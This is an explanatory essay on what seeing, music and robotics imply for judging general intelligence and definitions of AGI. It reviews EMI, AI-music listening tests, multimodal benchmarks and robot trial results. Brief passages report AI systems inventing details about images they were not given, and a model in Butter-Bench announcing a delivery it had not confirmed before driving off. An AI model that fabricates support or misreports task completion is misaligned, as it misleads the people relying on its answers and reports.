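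Blind people have general intelligence, so a machine's inability to see doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence. Blindness cuts off a source of information, but a blind person who hears a good description of a scene can reason about it as well as anyone else. When a model answers a question about an image incorrectly, a fair test is therefore to ask again with a good description of the image. If it then answers correctly, the original error came from missing visual information, as with blindness, but if it still answers incorrectly, the error counts against its general intelligence.

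By Guo and colleagues' figures, the models misperceived something visible in at least half of the errors, so a full description would probably have prevented those. The rest are harder to classify. Someone who can't see a video can still work out from an account of what a man did why he stopped running after a bus. Spatial judgement isn't purely visual either, since blind people learn by touch what fits where. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a test in which three leading models had to judge from a photograph whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf. The books would fit in the existing gaps, but all three models said no on every attempt. If they still said no when given the widths of the gaps and the books in text, the fault would lie in their spatial reasoning.

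Blind people also know that they can't see, and can ask someone who can. When Guo and colleagues removed the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra still answered some questions by choosing one of two options and inventing details to support it. It was right only 6.6 per cent of the time. Answering anyway is a fault of judgement more than of vision, and it would matter in any job that requires noticing when information is missing. But the model was asked for an answer, so the test doesn't show what it would do if it were free to say that it had no picture.

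The counting scores are enough to refute the claim that the models tested in November 2026 can do everything sighted people do. Counting questions would also help a judge in a Turing test that allowed pictures. A model with a 27.5 per cent chance of getting each question right would get three in a row right only about one time in fifty, if the questions are independent. The judge might soon need new questions, though, because the best score on clocks rose fivefold in a year.

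## What music adds

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had done so. Turing quoted this demand in his 1950 paper and replied that, taken strictly, it means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine. By the same standard, nobody can be sure that other people think, and we usually avoid the problem by politely assuming that everyone does.

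Turing thought Jefferson would accept an oral examination instead, such as the one about the summer's day. The machine would have to discuss its sonnet as well as write it. Programs now compose music that many listeners take for human work, but these programs usually can't discuss it.

### A program that imitated Chopin

David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began work on the program EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence) in 1981. According to the Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music*, he was putting off another piece and wanted a program that would write in his own style, so that rejecting its ideas would prompt him to think of better ones. EMI later imitated Bach, Chopin and other composers.

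Its method, according to Hofstadter's *Sounds Like Bach*, was to chop up a composer's pieces and reassemble them. Two rules kept the result coherent. Each voice had to flow from one fragment to the next much as it did in the originals, and each fragment had to go in a place similar to the one it came from. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece must fit both its neighbours and the picture.

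In the early 1980s, according to UC Santa Cruz (1996), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program that composed deep and original music, or became world chess champion, would need full human intelligence and even consciousness. In 1995 he played through a mazurka that the program EMI had composed in the style of Chopin, and was "truly shaken". He knew Chopin's mazurkas well. He writes in *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer* that he might not have accepted this one as Chopin's, but would easily have believed that a music student who loved Chopin had written it.

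Audiences were often fooled too. The Computer History Museum describes a test in Oregon where a pianist played one piece by EMI, one by the music professor Steve Larson and one by Bach, and the audience chose EMI's as the real Bach. At the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory teachers thought an EMI mazurka was by Chopin and a Chopin mazurka was by the computer. But when Hofstadter played short Bach-style pieces in his lectures, about two thirds of the audience usually identified the genuine Bach, which is better than guessing, so EMI did not reliably pass. The Eastman vote also involved only one pair of pieces, and teachers with similar training could easily all have made the same mistake.

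Human pianists helped EMI in these tests. Early reviewers complained that EMI's first disc, played by a computer-controlled piano, sounded stiff. Performing music convincingly is still a separate obstacle from composing it. In *From Score to Sound* (2026), listeners told a robot cellist apart from an intermediate human player far more often than chance, although non-musicians did much worse than the group as a whole.

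Hofstadter feared that Chopin, music in general, or the human mind was much shallower than he had thought, but he did not conclude that EMI had a mind. A less gloomy explanation is that EMI worked from Chopin's mazurkas, so some of the feeling Hofstadter heard may have been Chopin's, much as the meaning in a language model's output may come from the people who wrote its training text.

### Notation and sound

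Machines make music mainly by producing either notes or sound. Researchers concentrated on notes until 2022, according to *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025). A program can write notes as text. *PianoBench* (Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues, 2026) represents each note as a short group of symbols for its pitch, loudness, starting time and length. A language model can then predict the next symbol as it would predict the next word. Such models learn from scores and from note files, some of which software has transcribed from recordings. ChatMusician, for example, is a language model trained further on written tunes and text about music. A model like this can learn which chords tend to follow which, but not how a violin or a voice sounds.

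The other way is to generate sound directly from a description such as "sad country song with a female singer". This is harder because a CD stores 44,100 measurements per second for each channel. To reduce the amount of data, MusicGen, which Meta published in 2023, compresses each second of sound into 200 tokens. It learnt to predict these tokens from about 20,000 hours of recordings with written descriptions. The commercial services Suno and Udio produce whole songs with sung lyrics. They disclose little about how their systems work, but Suno acknowledged in a 2024 court case that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings. A model trained on recordings can learn singing, instruments and studio effects together.

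### What listeners can tell

The most widely reported blind test comes from the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos. In October 2025 they asked 9,000 adults in eight countries to listen to three tracks, two by AI and one by people, and say which were fully AI-generated. Deezer (2025) announced that 97 per cent failed, but did not explain the scoring. If success meant judging all three tracks correctly, someone guessing at random would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time, yet only 3 per cent of participants did. Unless many answered that they didn't know, participants must have been misled rather than unsure, like the judges who picked GPT-4.5 as the human over real people.

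The choice of tracks may explain much of this. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Neither account mentions any matching beyond genre. Three tracks are also too few to show how well people would do with others.

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) compared matched and unmatched pairs of songs. The AI songs were ones that Suno users had shared on Reddit, and the human songs were by independent artists. Each listener heard four pairs, each with one AI song and one human song. Two pairs were random, and two came from a set of ten in which the paired songs shared a genre and software had rated them as very similar in sound. A fifth pair checked attention by setting Beethoven's Fifth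 Symphony against a song whose lyrics stated that it wasn't human. The researchers kept the answers of 308 people who recognised the Beethoven and had not heard any of the other songs before.

When listeners named one song in a pair as the AI's, they were right 53 per cent of the time if the songs were paired at random, which is no better than chance. They were right 66 per cent of the time if the two songs were similar, and 75 per cent if the similar songs had lyrics. Random pairs were harder, probably because listeners can't tell which differences come from the machine when two songs differ in every respect.

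These percentages leave out the 43 per cent of answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. Every pair contained exactly one AI song, so all of those answers were wrong, and listeners were right only 34 per cent of the time overall. The benefit of matching is also less certain than it looks. The random pairs used only five AI songs, and when Figueiredo and colleagues allowed for some pairs being harder than others, the effect was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

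The odds of a correct answer were about 3.5 times as high for people who had played an instrument for over ten years as for those who had played for less than a year, and about 2.4 times as high for people who knew about AI music services as for those who didn't. Comments about vocals, sound quality and production were more common with correct answers.

Tests of notation models are usually smaller. *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) compared a few bars of a Beethoven piano sonata with a single machine-made passage. The researchers chose the passage to show the model at its best, so we can't judge its ordinary output from the comparison. In *TASTE* (2026), 22 listeners rated piano pieces without knowing their source. They rated the reference pieces highest for quality, but matched the model's pieces to their written descriptions more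 often, 78 per cent of the time against 70.

*Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) criticises musical Turing tests for conflating sounding human with sounding good. In *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners, mostly students, rated the quality of songs. Songs from the AI services Udio and Riffusion ranked above human songs, while Suno's ranked slightly below. Under the usual interpretation of such rankings, listeners would prefer a Riffusion song to a human one about 60 per cent of the time.

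### Why few people play AI tracks

AI songs can please listeners, but Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer. The service receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. In 2025, up to 85 per cent of the streams of these tracks were fraudulent, which typically means that someone used software to play them and collect royalties.

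These figures are weak evidence about quality. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so most listeners never come across them. Someone who uploads thousands of tracks to collect royalties from fake plays doesn't need to make them good or promote them. New songs by unknown human musicians also attract few listeners, because they compete with decades of familiar music. A fair comparison would give AI tracks and new human tracks the same exposure and measure how often people finished or saved them.

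The share of streams has also grown from about 0.5 per cent in November 2025, when Deezer was receiving some 50,000 AI tracks a day. In the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent already had at least one such track. These were different groups, and one track is enough to count, but the gap suggests that AI songs often go unnoticed outside experiments too.

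### How well machines listen

Making music and understanding it are separate abilities in machines. In *The MUSE Benchmark*, Carone, Roman and Ripollés (2025) gave ten listening tasks to four multimodal models and 200 people, including six expert musicians. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, on nine of the tasks.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All people | Musicians | Chance |
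|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice notes outside the key | 100 | 74 | 90 | 50 |
| Identify the shape of a melody | 97 | 70 | 95 | 25 |
| Compare two rhythms | 97 | 93 | 100 | 50 |
| Notice a change of key | 88 | 65 | 92 | 50 |
| Compare melodies at different pitches | 81 | 93 | 100 | 50 |
| Choose the more syncopated rhythm | 69 | 60 | 92 | 50 |
| Compare chord sequences | 67 | 61 | 85 | 50 |
| Tell major from minor chords | 58 | 67 | 83 | 50 |
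| Count the beats in a group | 47 | 44 | 73 | 33 |

Gemini did better than the average person on most tasks but clearly worse than musicians on those that need musical training. Six musicians are too few for precise comparisons, and newer models may do better. Carone and colleagues also asked Gemini to explain its reasoning about syncopation (accents off the main beat). The explanations supported the right conclusion in all 37 correct answers, but only four gave an accurate count of the off-beat notes, so the model could discuss rhythm convincingly without having heard it accurately.

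Newer tests don't compare models with musicians, but they separate hearing from musical reasoning by giving the same model the same music as sound and as written notes. This is like giving a model a good description of a picture it has misread. The table shows percentages of correct answers, and the last column shows the score a model could get without the music or by chance.

| Test | Model | From notes | From sound | Without music |
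|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradshaw and colleagues, piano passages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 80 | 64 |
| Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič (2026), in *Music I Care About*, choral pieces | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75 | 31 | 20 (chance) |
| Liessens Dujardin, Yu and Miao (2026), in *MuSP-Bench*, details of performances | Muse Spark 1.2 | 39 | 4 | 7 |

GPT-6 Astra, which received only notes, got the best score on the piano questions, 93 per cent. Faulty transcriptions or a wrong answer key caused five of its 17 errors. The best models therefore seem to have much less trouble with musical reasoning than with hearing. The size of the gap depends on the question, though. Liessens Dujardin and colleagues asked, for example, how many times a performer played a particular bass note short in the first eight seconds. When they asked about key or style instead, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus got 79 per cent right from sound. Some questions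 in the choral test referred to voices that may be impossible to pick out of the mixed recording.

Models also have trouble with the structure of songs, and in *BASS* (2026) they often confused verses with choruses. Specialised software has made more progress in finding mistakes in a performance. *RUMAA* (2025) describes a system that compares a piano performance with its score to find extra and missed notes, although the system struggles with recordings longer than a minute. The closest comparison between a general-purpose model and musicians tested whether they noticed notes outside the key, and Gemini did better than the musicians. That test doesn't cover wrong notes that belong to the key, which a teacher would also notice.

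### What specialised generators imply for the text test

Cope's program EMI could compose a mazurka that fooled music professors, but it couldn't explain the chords or do anything besides compose. It shows that a machine can pass for a composer without general intelligence. Block's lookup machine was meant to show the same for conversation, but unlike EMI, nobody could build it.

A chatbot connected to a music generator could answer questions about a song, but the connection alone would not meet Turing's demand. The chatbot might be describing the request it sent to the generator rather than the song it got back. A judge could check by asking about something that wasn't in the request, such as where the singer takes a breath.

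EMI is not a counterexample to the claim that passing a thorough text test shows general intelligence. Even if a machine can pass as a composer without general intelligence, a machine may still need it to pass in conversation. A concert audience can't question the composer. If a musician could play the machine a phrase and ask for a variation, the test would still cover only music, whereas a judge in a typed conversation can ask about anything from harmony to a quarrel between friends or a leaking tap.

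EMI weakens one reason for believing that passing the Turing test implies general intelligence: the feeling that nothing without a mind like ours could talk as we do. Hofstadter, who knew music well, felt the same about music. He could keep that view by deciding that EMI's music wasn't deep after all, but then his audiences' votes would show that people can't reliably tell deep music from music that isn't. People may overestimate what conversation requires in the same way.

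The comparison with music weakens the evidence from a pass less when the judge makes more use of the freedom to ask questions. Most judges in the five-minute games made small talk, so they were not much better placed than Hofstadter's audiences. A judge who spends two hours moving between subjects and following up on answers is much better placed.

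## What robotics adds

Human pianists performed the mazurkas that Cope's program composed. Computers that beat the best chess players also needed someone to move the pieces, as noted in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) by Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots. Robots can now do some physical tasks like these themselves. One company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months. But even good robots fail at nearly half of their chores in homes they have never been in.

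### From camera images to joint movements

Most of the leading robots that handle objects run a vision-language-action model. Developers usually start with a multimodal model already trained on text and pictures, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Many recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put a plate on the stove. The model controlling the robot receives the instruction, the latest camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. It produces a short sequence of joint movements, often covering about a second, that lowers the arm and opens the gripper. The robot carries out some or all of them, the cameras take new pictures, and the model produces the next sequence. If the plate has slid to the left, the new pictures show it and the model adjusts the next movements.

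Large models are too slow to correct every movement, so some designs divide the work. In Figure's *Helix*, a system for humanoid robots, a slower model interprets the scene and the instruction, and a faster one uses the result to send movement commands 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version that adds a layer for balance, trained entirely in simulation in more than 200,000 parallel environments. The fast model now also receives input from touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms.

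Text and pictures can teach a model what a plate looks like and that a robot must pick it up before carrying it. They contain little about how hard to grip a wet plate, how to stay balanced while lifting it, or what to do when it starts to slip. Physical Intelligence observes that nobody posts instructions for moving your arm to clean a greasy pan, because people know how to do it but can't explain it. A robot has to learn this from recordings of movement and its results, or from practice in simulation.

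Physical Intelligence measured what each kind of data contributes to its model π0.5 by leaving some out. It reports that the model followed instructions 86 per cent of the time with familiar kinds of objects, and that leaving out pictures and text from the web made no difference. The figure fell to 74 per cent without recordings from other types of robot, and to 66 per cent without recordings from robots in many other homes. Web data should matter more for objects that the robot recordings don't cover.

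A newer model had little training data on air fryers. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the developers found only two of their own recordings of a robot closing one, plus some from a public collection. When they told the robot simply to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when someone talked it through the steps. In an early experiment that BusinessGhana describes, the robot's success rate rose from 5 to 95 per cent after the researchers spent half an hour rewording the instructions. The robot could already make the necessary movements, so the weakness was in planning the steps or understanding the original wording.

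### When a language model directs the robot

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real settings, used a robot with no arms to study planning separately. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) had language models direct a small wheeled robot through the stages of delivering butter. The models could take photographs, look at a map, choose where to drive and send messages. Each model tried six tasks, five times each. Three people controlled the same robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance. The table shows how often the three best models and the people succeeded.

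| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the parcels near the door | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which parcel contains butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where to | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Divide a long route into short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
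| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Some of these failures were misjudgements about people and others were spatial, so poor dexterity can't explain them. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived, then left for its charger six seconds later. Claude turned the wrong way while trying to get a better view of a bag, wrote "I'm lost!" and gave up. Even Claude's 60 per cent on route planning was probably luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls until the robot happened to drift round a corner. A version of Gemini that Google had trained further for reasoning about physical settings averaged only 27 per cent. With five attempts per task, small differences between models mean little, but the gap between models and people is too large to be chance.

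Newer models are better at directing robots, though still unreliable. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study for Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models from several companies, mostly in simulation. When the models had to specify every movement of a robot arm in kitchen tasks, they succeeded between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the time. The researchers paused the simulation while a model worked out its next move, so slowness did not cause the failures. Pausing matters most for a robot with legs, which needs about 83 commands a second to keep its balance. The language models could give only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, 200 to 400 times too slow.

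All the language models did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model that proposed the movements. On familiar tasks, their supervision made that model perform worse because they overrode good proposals. But on three new tasks that the vision-language-action model always failed alone, Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the language models, succeeded in a significant share of attempts when supervising it. Some of what a language model learns from text and pictures therefore helps a robot in unfamiliar situations, provided something else controls the joints.

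Berman and colleagues also found that the models had trouble keeping track of where things were. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten arm tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent when it could move a pointer over the camera image to read off distances. In navigation, a compass reading helped every model more consistently than extra views of the scene did. No model controlling a real robot dog completed a loop of the office corridors using vision alone. When a glass door reflected the target, one model sent the robot charging at the door.

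Programming a robot is easier for these models than steering one. In a follow-up to the experiment in *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the software for a robot dog on its own. Benzinga reports that the model matched or beat two teams of people on the tasks tested but couldn't control the dog precisely enough to push a beach ball back to the start.

### Success rates in homes and workplaces

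Videos of robots usually show successes, so they reveal little about how often the robots fail. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), written for Epoch AI, reviews measured results. The table combines its figures with results from two later reports. *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (Robohorizon, 2026) covers work at a laundry and a warehouse, and *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) covers Figure's tests in homes.

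| Task | Success | Speed | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in warehouses | Over 99% | Close to human | Rare |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | 60% of human | None |
| Sorting parcels for an hour | 95% | A quarter of human | – |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | – | – |
| Folding harder clothes, such as jeans | 75% | A tenth of human or less | – |
| Laundry work at a cleaner's | – | – | 8% of the time |
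| Packing orders in a warehouse | – | 165 items an hour | Remote team |
| Tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% | – | – |

Robots do best where people can arrange the workplace around them and the items they handle vary little. Human help is easy to overlook in figures on robots' performance. A robot that needs help 8 per cent of the time occupies a person for about five minutes in every hour. In a statement published by Physical Intelligence, one of its customers mentions "less fatigue for our remote intervention team".

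Figure counted a household trial as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. If making a bed took 20 steps and every one had to succeed, an overall success rate of 56 per cent would mean a rate of about 97 per cent per step. Raising the rate per step to 99.5 per cent would bring the overall rate to about 90 per cent. Small gains in the reliability of each step can therefore make a robot much more useful, although robots that can retry a failed step need less improvement.

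Nearly all these numbers come from companies that sell the robots or the models. Independent comparisons are rare because robot trials are expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that robotics has no equivalent of the public rankings for chatbots. Rivière and Denain found few tests of whether a skill carries over to new objects or places, and they recommend assuming that it doesn't unless someone has shown that it does.

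### A test without words

*React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) proposes a nonverbal Turing test to measure whether a robot behaves like a person, which success rates on jobs don't measure. The judge interacts with an embodied character for a minute without speaking, then says whether a person is controlling it remotely. The machine passes if most judges think a person is controlling it.

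No machine has taken the test yet. In the first trial, 20 participants each met six animated characters on a screen, including a penguin and a banana. Participants pulled faces, danced, pretended to throw punches and tried to peel the banana. The researchers had told them that the characters were autonomous, but people secretly controlled all six, and only 8 of the 20 participants suspected that a person controlled any of them. The result is hard to interpret because participants were given false information, but it suggests that a character's appearance and response delays could affect verdicts as much as its behaviour does. A fair comparison would therefore need the same character under human and machine control. Even then, a character on a screen can't pour water or catch a ball, so the test covers only a small part of what Harnad's Total Turing Test requires.

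### Moravec's paradox and driverless cars

In 1988 the computer scientist Hans Moravec observed that computers were good at chess, mathematics and intelligence tests but lacked "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". The psychologist Steven Pinker later summarized this as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard", a line quoted in *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*. The observation, known as Moravec's paradox, also applies among physical skills. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) pointed out that humanoid robots could do backflips but often had trouble climbing stairs or picking up a glass of water.

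The usual explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors had to move about and handle objects to survive, but had little need for mathematics such as calculus. Human brains are therefore very good at physical tasks, and we don't notice how difficult those tasks are.

How long a skill has been evolving is a poor predictor of how hard it is for machines to master. Running is far older than language, but humanoid robots now run faster than people, according to Jonathan Roberts, a professor of robotics who wrote about the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Reading a clock is a recent skill, but the best multimodal model still misread a third of the clocks on ClockBench.

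Physical Intelligence suggests that the paradox comes from a shortage of data. The company sells a product based on this idea, but the idea explains exceptions such as running better than evolution does. A robot can practise running millions of times in simulation, because software can calculate fairly well how a foot meets the ground. Wet sponges and crumpled shirts are much harder to simulate. The two explanations are also compatible, because evolution made physical skills so automatic that people never wrote down how they do them, and machines that learn from writing therefore don't acquire them.

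Driving suggests that tolerance for error also matters. Humans did not evolve to drive, yet engineers worked on driverless cars for decades before the cars carried paying passengers. Grasping has taken even longer. A car mainly has to steer, accelerate and brake while avoiding contact with other objects. Rivière and Denain give the example of a robot that can be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when picking up a glass.

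Driverless cars now operate widely, though within set areas and sometimes with people monitoring them. Even the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is sceptical of humanoids, writes that we have come to expect human-level city driving from these cars. A system can drive this well without being able to discuss a sonnet or do anything else, so it no more has general intelligence than a chess program does. Driving skill alone wouldn't show that a machine had general intelligence, which matters for anyone who argues that a chatbot lacks it because it can't drive. A physical test of general intelligence would have to be as varied as a good conversation, with tasks that nobody had prepared the machine for.

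### Whether video can teach dexterity

Companies that make humanoid robots hope to teach them a wide range of tasks from video of people. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure announced that it was building a huge training dataset with the help of a property company that owns over 100,000 homes. Figure's robots had already learnt to navigate cluttered rooms entirely from video filmed from a person's point of view.

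In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that such video leaves out touch, the most important information. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long, although she could still see her hand and feel the forces in her muscles.

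Brooks also draws on earlier successes in machine learning. Programs learnt to recognise speech after telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and pictures and text were also in forms designed for people to use at a distance. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch and play it back. In 2025 Brooks expected the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

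Those who expect scale to be enough can point to rapid progress. In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots and expected them to take years. Within months a robot from Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Figure then began paying people to film themselves doing chores, and it plans to spend a billion dollars on the project in a year, according to Koetsier's *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore* (2026). With the company's data on human behaviour, Figure's model completed 56 per cent of the trials in unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 per cent without it.

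This is good evidence that recordings of people help robots, but it doesn't refute Brooks, because handling towels and bedding requires little sense of touch. Holson had already explained that a robot can fold a towel with an error of one to three centimetres and can see whether it has hold of the cloth. Unlocking a door with a key is a better counterexample, since Holson considered it extremely hard without a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robot did it, but took about five times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain suspect it had learnt those particular locks, because it turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole.

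Figure has added touch sensors to its robots' fingertips, which suggests that it doesn't expect cameras alone to be enough. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 could control a whole humanoid, but dexterity was still a weakness, according to *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026). In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a successor that is meant to be more dexterous.

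### Intelligence, data or hardware

Clumsy hands, like blindness, are not in themselves a sign of low intelligence. To find out why a robot fails, researchers can first have a skilled person operate it, seeing and feeling only what its sensors detect. If the person fails too, the hardware is at fault. Hardware limits made two of Holson's challenges impossible for Physical Intelligence's robot. One was to hang up a shirt that had a sleeve inside out, but the robot's gripper was too wide to fit into the sleeve.

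Physical Intelligence compared its π0.7 model with human operators on a pair of heavy industrial arms. The model had no recordings of these arms folding laundry, but The Decoder reports that it folded T-shirts successfully 80 per cent of the time. Expert operators with an average of 375 hours' practice on other robots did about equally well on their first attempts with these arms, so the model's failures on this task don't show that it is worse than a person at using the hardware. The same method could test Brooks's claim about touch. If skilled operators can light matches through a robot that gives them no sense of touch, touch is less essential than he thinks.

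If the person succeeds where the model fails, the next step is to change only the training data, keeping the robot and the model's design the same. Figure's rise from 9 to 56 per cent is a result of this kind. Physical Intelligence ran a similar test on Holson's challenges. Its model, already trained on many robots and tasks, succeeded 52 per cent of the time after further training, with under nine hours of new recordings for most tasks. An ordinary multimodal model without the earlier robot training never succeeded after the same further training. Much of the failure at handling objects therefore comes from a lack of physical data.

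But needing so much data may be a sign of limited intelligence. Most people can work an unfamiliar latch after a minute, without nine hours of demonstrations. They have a lifetime of handling things to draw on, so a fair comparison needs a model with extensive physical training. Researchers could give that model and a person the same robot, a kind of task new to both, and ten minutes of practice. If the model learnt about as fast as the person, its earlier failures would have been due to missing data. If it still needed hours of demonstrations for every new task, and people could use the robot well, it would be worse than people at learning, which most definitions of general intelligence include.

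The failures in *Butter-Bench* are harder to excuse, because the task required no hands and people succeeded with the same information. Berman and colleagues found a similar limit when models planned a robot's whole route from a map. Practice helped on a simple L-shaped corridor, where Mythos Preview needed only one example. On harder courses, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed any trials, even after twenty practice runs.

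## How definitions of AGI count seeing, hearing and physical skill

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same complaint about Huang within hours, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

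Published definitions of AGI differ on whether it has to see and whether it has to handle things. Astra's trouble with counting objects in pictures is evidence against these claims only if sight is required, and the clumsiness of robots matters only if physical skill is.

### Cognitive definitions

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997 for systems that could serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, popularised a narrower meaning, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), Legg and others at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a scale with five levels of performance. An Emerging system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A Competent one matches at least the median skilled adult, an Expert one the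 top 10 per cent and a Virtuoso one the top 1 per cent, while a Superhuman one outperforms everyone.

To count as AGI at one of these levels, a system must perform at that level on most of a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI is closest to what people usually mean by "AGI". In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT as Emerging.

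"Levels of AGI" rejects the Turing test as a criterion because in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. Even a long, strict test wouldn't show that a machine is Competent at tax law or organic chemistry, because the machine can pass by seeming like one ordinary person, who may know nothing about either. To be Competent at a subject, it must match the median among people who have studied it.

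Morris and colleagues count interpreting a photograph or a recording toward AGI because it is a non-physical task, but they don't list the required tasks or say how much sight and hearing should count. They think physical skill makes a system more general but don't require it, and note that most definitions concern cognitive tasks and that robots' physical abilities lag behind AI's cognitive ones. They allow that a machine may need a body to learn some things about the world. In that case, building AGI would involve giving it a body, but the definition still wouldn't require one.

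A later framework from the same company, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), is more specific about the senses. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and social cognition, and proposes comparing a system on each one with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Perception includes many abilities of sight and hearing, such as counting objects and locating a sound. The framework leaves out the details of touch and smell because their importance for intelligence is unclear. It puts control of a body under "generation", along with writing and speaking.

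### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores an AI on ten abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the score, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

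| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Vision has 4 points for perception, 3 for producing images and video, 2 for visual reasoning and 1 for scanning a complex picture. GPT-5 got 2 points for perception, 2 for producing images and video, and none for the rest. Hearing has 4 points for speech recognition, 3 for the quality of the machine's own voice, and 1 each for the sounds that make up words, rhythm and musical judgement. GPT-5 got all 4 points for speech recognition but none for rhythm or musical judgement.

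The senses account for at least 28 points rather than 20, because working memory includes another 4 for remembering and transforming what one has seen, 2 for what one has heard, and 2 for combining different kinds of input.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skill because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". This is a good reason to ignore weak grippers, but it doesn't explain why sight and hearing count while touch doesn't, since all three depend on sensors. The underlying theory doesn't explain it either. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, one standard version of the theory also lists abilities of smell, touch and movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory and, citing the importance of the body in human cognition, gives physical skill half the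 weight:

generality = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

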